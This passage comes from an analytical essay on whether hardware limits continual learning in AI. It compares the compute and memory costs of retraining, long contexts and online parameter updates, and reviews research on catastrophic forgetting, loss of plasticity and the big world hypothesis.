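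The company does not appear to have published any experiments so far. Constantin noted in September that it was ten months old and had no product. She also observed that it was reassembling a team from one period of DeepMind's history. Of the six people who joined as "cofounders" that month, three had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the StarCraft program that learned partly from human games.

In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, criticizes the comparison with animals that Sutton often makes. Karpathy points out that a newborn zebra can run within an hour or so. It cannot have learned that by trial and error, so most of the ability must have come from evolution. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give a network a starting point without the enormous amount of computation estimated in the evolution anchor. On this view, no animal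 learns from a random starting point, as a machine with random parameters would have to.

Silver could answer that AlphaZero didn't need an inborn head start like the zebra's either. That reply works for chess, where the rules fit on a page and every game produces a score. Ineffable will test whether it works for anything much larger. If training with about 10^27 FLOP and no human data produced a general-purpose system, premise 1 would fail as an argument about present hardware. A failed attempt would be much weaker evidence for the sceptic, because the company might have had enough chips but the wrong algorithm.

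## What does learning without end demand of hardware?

Silver wants a machine that never stops learning, and premise 2 of the sceptical argument is that learning over long periods takes more computation. How much more depends on how the machine learns from new experience. Its developers can train a new model on all the experience so far, keep the experience in the model's context, or let the model's parameters change while it is in use.

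To compare the requirements, suppose the 10^11-parameter model from earlier sections learns for twenty years, fifteen hours a day, or about 4 × 10^8 seconds. At ten tokens a second, about twice as fast as people read, it would take in 4 × 10^9 tokens. Video would supply far more data, so the table also includes a stream a thousand times larger.

| Method | FLOP at 10 tokens a second | FLOP at 10,000 tokens a second | Time on Colossus 2 at the higher rate |
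|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch every month | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 days |
| Keeping everything in the context | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^31 | 1,300 years |
| Updating the parameters in use | 2.4 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1 hour |

Five of the six totals are small next to the 2 × 10^28 FLOP that Colossus 2 can perform in a year.

### Retraining on everything

Suppose equal batches of data arrive every month, and developers train a new model from scratch each time on all the batches so far. The first model learns from one batch and the 120th from 120. Over ten years the total is

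1 + 2 + … + 120 = 120 × 121 ÷ 2 = 7,260 batches

which is about 60 times the 120 batches that a model would process if it learned each one once. Over twenty years the ratio rises to about 120. Developers can lower it by retraining less often. With one new model a year, ten years cost only 5.5 times as much as learning each batch once, though the model is then up to a year out of date.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes retraining from scratch as the most common way to add substantial new data. A model that started from human text would also have to repeat its pretraining each time it was retrained. For the example model, 240 monthly repeats would take 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, or about four weeks on Colossus 2.

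Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested a method that needs less computation than retraining from scratch, using 114 monthly snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the first snapshot, then updated it with each later one. Half the tokens in each update came from earlier months (replay), and they adjusted the model in smaller steps as the years went on. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, about one every two years, on 1.16 trillion tokens in total. The updated model predicted web text from the whole period about as well with 440 billion tokens, 2.6 times fewer. By the same accounting, retraining at every snapshot would have taken about 19 trillion tokens.

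The updated model did worse than the retrained ones on a set of 22 standard tests, scoring 49.3 to their 50.6. Replay improved results on mathematics and on NumPy, an old programming library, but worsened them on PyTorch, because many of the replayed pages dated from before PyTorch's release. Li and colleagues found no updating method that beat retraining on every test.

Erden (2025) argues in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that replay's demands for memory and computation "explode" because the longer a system learns, the more old data it has to store and process. That is true of a system that replays everything. If old data gets a fixed share of each update instead, the computation needed each month stays constant, but each old month gets a shrinking part of that share. After ten years, every earlier month would supply only about 0.4 per cent of the tokens in an update. Erden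 expects old knowledge to become so diluted that the system effectively loses it. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this takes more than eleven years for web text, which is very repetitive, but a skill that the machine practised once, in its third month, might disappear much sooner.

Storage is a problem for some kinds of data but not others. The 2.9 trillion tokens that Li and colleagues made available for training would fit on one large hard drive, but industrial machines can produce more sensor data than a factory can keep. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026), models at the engineering company Bosch had to predict maintenance needs for 25 product configurations introduced over five years. Methods designed for continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives, which included training a separate model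 for each configuration.

### Keeping experience in the context

Keeping experience in the context leaves the parameters alone, but the transformer has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. For the token at position t, this takes about 4 × layers × width × t operations, so over T tokens the total is

2 × layers × width × T²

In the example model, with 80 layers and a width of 10,000, the comparisons over 4 × 10^9 tokens would take 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 32,000 times as much as everything else.

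Memory is a tighter limit. At 0.4 megabytes per token, the transformer's record of twenty years of experience at ten tokens a second would fill 1.6 petabytes, the memory of 20,000 H100s. Renting them for one learner would cost about $50,000 an hour. At 10,000 tokens a second, the record would fill 20 million H100s, as many AI chips as had been sold by the end of 2025. Premise 2 therefore holds for a machine that keeps a rich stream of experience in full and searches all of it at every step.

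*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) points out that years after a lecture, someone may still use what it taught them even if they have forgotten its first word. The paper's model attends to only the last 8,000 tokens, but it also compresses what it reads into its parameters. After every thousand tokens, it takes a gradient step to get better at predicting those tokens, so the parameters can retain information that has left the attention window.

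Ordinary training produces parameters that work best when left unchanged. Tandon and colleagues instead trained the starting parameters so that the model would predict well after updating itself. To save computation, they limited the updates to the last quarter of the network, and they added fixed layers there to protect what the model already knew. With 3 billion parameters and a context of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text at least as well as one with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster. The computation it needs per token does not grow with the length of the context. But 128,000 tokens is only about three and a half hours of the ten-token-per-second stream, so the experiment does not show whether the method would work over years.

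Updating all the parameters on a long context is less attractive. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that one such update takes as much computation as generating 1.2 times as many tokens as the context contains. The update also makes the stored record useless, because the old parameters produced it. The paper proposes changing only the part of the attention mechanism that forms queries, which keeps the record valid.

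### Changing the parameters in use

If a model learns from everything it processes, it needs about 6 operations per parameter for each token instead of 2, so its computation triples. It quadruples if the model generates its output first and then processes it again to learn from it. At 10,000 tokens a second, the example model would need 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which about 15 H100s can supply at 40 per cent utilisation. Twenty years of processing and learning at this rate would take less than half the computation of the model's original training.

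Learning without end also needs more memory. With Adam, a popular training method, each parameter typically takes up 16 bytes. Two hold the parameter, two hold its gradient, and twelve hold a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs 1.6 terabytes, the memory of 20 H100s, while the parameters alone would fit on three.

The cost is much higher for a company whose many users each want a model that learns from them. Users of a fixed model can share chips for as little as 5 cents an hour each. If every user had a separate copy that kept learning, each copy would need 20 chips, which together cost $50 an hour. The price per user would rise a thousandfold, although the amount of arithmetic would only triple.

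Some compromises need less hardware. A method called LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones, so users can still share most of the model. Companies can also collect data from many users and then make one update for all of them. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, describes the coding tool Cursor doing this in the interview published by Sequoia Capital. He objects that a person who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others.

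The machine in the sceptical argument avoids most of this problem because it is a single learner and doesn't need a copy for each customer. Its owners could also copy it once it had learned something. Sutton expects people to do this with robots, so that each new one starts with what an earlier one learned.

### Why new learning destroys old knowledge

In theory, updating the parameters in use requires far fewer computing resources than the other two methods, but it often damages the model. The gradient for a new example indicates how to change the parameters to reduce the error on that example, regardless of how the change affects older tasks. After enough updates, performance on the older tasks can fall sharply, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

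A shortage of hardware is not the main cause of forgetting. Erden describes a standard demonstration in which a network learns several tasks one after another and loses the earlier ones. The same network can learn them all if it trains on them together, so it has room for all of them. Li and colleagues found that models with 1 billion parameters forgot more than those with 3 billion, but that adding replay reduced forgetting much more than tripling the size did.

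Javed says that updating a whole model on a single example harms the model's other knowledge. Cursor gets around this by using large batches from many users, but a robot or a personal assistant has only one stream of experience. Sutton, interviewed alongside him, calls forgetting "totally curable". His first remedy is to give every parameter its own learned step size, so that most parameters hardly move when a new example arrives. Javed doesn't think developers can add this to an existing model, because the system has to learn its step sizes along with everything else, so they would have to pay to train a new model from scratch.

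Other researchers have reduced forgetting in existing models by changing fewer parameters. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses layers that work like a large table of memory slots, and updates only a few slots. The model learned new facts while losing much less of its general knowledge and school mathematics than models trained with LoRA or with updates to every parameter. In a follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), updating every parameter also severely damaged the model's mathematical reasoning, and taught it little.

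These methods take little computation by the standards of pretraining:

- *SAE-FD* (2026) taught a model with 7 billion parameters eight tasks in sequence, using 5,000 examples of each and a single H100. It saved some of the model's internal activity from earlier tasks and penalised changes to it. The model's average accuracy was 53.4 per cent, and its scores on old tasks fell by only 0.7 points. With replay, the average was 49.7 per cent and the fall 3.8 points. The method took 1.85 times as long as plain LoRA, and this overhead didn't grow with the number of tasks. Storage did grow, by about 0.8 gigabytes per task.
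- *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) reports 6 to 10 hours on one Nvidia A100, or the equivalent, for each stage of training a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. At $2.50 an hour, that is at most $25. It warns that a model can keep its accuracy while its answers lose their grounding in the evidence, so ordinary test scores may miss some of the damage.

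Eight tasks make a very short test of lifelong learning, but at $25 a stage, a lack of chips is unlikely to be what prevents longer ones. If SAE-FD's storage kept growing at the same rate, a million tasks would need 800 terabytes, which is a lot for one model but would fit on ordinary disks in a data centre.

Pretraining also seems to protect models from forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a study of models that control robots, notes that most earlier research on forgetting used fairly small networks trained from scratch, and that studies of language models found less forgetting after pretraining, though still some. A machine that starts from nothing would lack this protection at first. It might acquire some from its own early experience, but the studies of pretrained models can't show how much.

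### Networks that stop being able to learn

Besides forgetting old things, a network can lose its ability to learn new ones. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues call this loss of plasticity, and they demonstrated it with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They paired its 1,000 classes to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 small pictures, going through them 250 times, and then tested it on 200 others.

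The tasks didn't get harder, so a network that could still learn should have kept scoring about the same. Networks got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. This happened at every learning rate that Dohare and colleagues show, although some networks improved at first.

In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five classes of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first, its earlier training made it more accurate than a network retrained from scratch at each stage. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. Forgetting does not explain the decline, because the network kept training on the old classes.

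The third experiment most resembles the machine in the sceptical argument, because the learner began with random parameters and learned by trial and error. It controlled the eight joints of a simulated ant and received rewards for moving forward efficiently. Every 2 million steps, the floor became more or less slippery. A standard reinforcement-learning method did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when the floor stayed the same, the ant's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every attempt.

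Many units in the networks had stopped responding to almost any input, and others had become redundant. The parameters had often grown large, which makes them harder to change. A network begins with random parameters, so its units start out doing different things, and gradient descent gradually reduces this variety without restoring it.

Dohare and colleagues' solution, continual backpropagation, keeps adding variety. For each unit, it keeps a running average of how much the unit contributes to the next layer:

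new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing parameters|

Every so often, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest utility, gives it new random incoming parameters and sets its outgoing parameters to zero, so the change doesn't disturb what the network already does. A new unit has no utility yet, so the algorithm doesn't replace it for a set number of updates. In the second experiment, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

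This removed the loss of plasticity in both image experiments, and the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps on the unchanging floor, though it also needed a slight penalty on large parameters. The extra arithmetic is tiny compared with a backward pass. Using a much larger network instead did not prevent the loss. On a simpler task with handwritten digits, networks with 10,000 units per layer lost less of their ability to learn than those with 100, but they had still lost some after 150 tasks.

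The results are good evidence that the problem is in the standard algorithms, but they don't support Sutton's claim that forgetting is curable, because the first experiment never tested old tasks again and the second deliberately let the network keep practising old classes. The networks were also very small by today's standards. Dohare and colleagues wrote that a systematic study takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training one network, which ruled out studying language models this way in 2024. For a model like Li and colleagues' largest, a study on Colossus 2 would now take only a day and a half, even at the higher figure. For the 10^11-parameter example model, it would take between four months and three years.

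Li and colleagues' models still learned each new month's data well, on average, across 113 updates. That is mildly reassuring, but Dohare and colleagues note that the loss of learning ability may not appear at all over a small number of tasks.

### The big world hypothesis

The big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton set out in 2024, implies that no machine will ever finish learning. An agent can only approximate the world, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is and what is happening around it. A person who moves to another city learns new streets and can forget the old ones.

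They think more hardware would not change this. One reason, reported in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to learn. Javed adds that the world contains other agents, and that if the two largest systems in the world are equally complex, neither can hold a complete model of the other. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the theory of AI, makes a related point about a single agent. Because the agent is part of its environment, an exact model of the environment would have to include an exact model of the agent, as big as the agent itself.

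A rival view, the platonic representation hypothesis, predicts that training on enough varied data leads an agent towards the underlying rules that generate reality. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* explains that, if this is right, an agent trained in rich enough simulations should cope with the real world without further learning. Both hypotheses could be partly right, since an agent could know the laws of physics without knowing what its neighbour is thinking.

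### A proof about agents that stop learning

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) states the idea mathematically. It models the world as a computer that can run any program, such as Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid in which each cell turns black or white according to its eight neighbours. An agent is a program running in a finite patch of the grid. However big the patch is, the world is bigger, and there are patterns of behaviour that the agent cannot produce.

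They then define a quantity called interactivity, where K is Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest-program length:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

An agent that repeats one action forever scores low, because its future is simple. One that acts at random also scores low, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. To score high, an agent must behave in complicated ways that its past helps to predict. This is similar to the novelty and learnability that Hughes and colleagues require of an open-ended system.

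Nobody can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with the agent's errors in predicting its own future observations and actions. The score is then the errors the agent would make if it stopped learning now, minus the errors it makes if it continues. They prove that an agent trying to maximise this score is limited by its finite capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

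The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because if the agent stops learning, the two sets of errors are the same and the score is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent with some other goal, such as winning at chess or running a warehouse, would do badly if it stopped learning. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent with high interactivity could learn any less demanding behaviour, which would connect their score to ordinary goals, but they don't prove it.

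They also tested which networks can keep a high score. The agent observed only its own actions and tried to choose ones that it could predict after further learning but not before. A deep network with ReLU, a simple nonlinear step used in many networks, soon collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. A deep linear network, which leaves that step out, kept its score, and its actions settled into a slowly changing wave. Making the linear network wider helped a little, and making it deeper helped a lot.

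Extra hardware therefore helped only the linear network, which could already keep learning. But a linear network with many layers can represent only what a single linear layer can, so it could not replace the networks behind today's AI. One standard design failed on this task, but that doesn't mean all nonlinear networks will. In Dohare and colleagues' experiments, continual backpropagation kept nonlinear networks learning.

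### Whether any amount of hardware is enough

If a machine always has more to learn, as the big world hypothesis holds, no fixed number of operations is enough for it to learn everything. A sceptic could cite this in support of premise 2, but no computer could meet that standard, so failing it isn't a particular shortcoming of present hardware. The standard would also rule out people, who are general-purpose learners with finite brains and a very incomplete picture of the world.

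The hypothesis is an argument for approximation. An agent that keeps learning needs only enough capacity for its current situation and whatever it has to carry over, while one that can't relearn needs enough for every situation it might meet. Continual learning could therefore reduce the hardware a machine needs at any moment, if the machine learns fast enough to keep up with changes around it.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel gives what he considers the strongest version of Sutton's case against language models: they can't learn on the job, so continual learning will need a new architecture however much developers scale them up. The claim is that more hardware won't help, not that the world has too little of it. Javed agrees that the gap is "absolutely an algorithmic gap".

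### Twenty watts

Oak Lab, Sutton and Javed's company in Toronto, aims to close that gap. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and thinks they need fundamentally new ideas. The company aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses.

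Javed says this aim is impossible with current technology, because just keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks it could be possible in five to ten years with the right algorithms. Sutton reasons that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 by then.

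Recent trends are slower than that. Computation per watt at the largest data centres has been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Over ten years that is a factor of 29, which would reduce 2,000 watts to about 70. Reaching 2,000 watts now would also be hard, because a trillion parameters at 16-bit precision fill the memory of 25 H100s, which need about 42,000 watts with cooling and other overheads.

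The arithmetic is closer to the target than the memory. Learning from ten tokens a second with a trillion parameters takes 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At 20 watts, that requires 3 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, only about five times what an H100 achieves at peak speed with the same overheads. Javed believes better algorithms could already beat 2,000 watts, but he expects results to get worse before they get better, which he thinks will keep the large companies from trying. Sutton hopes to have the new learning methods working within a couple of years.
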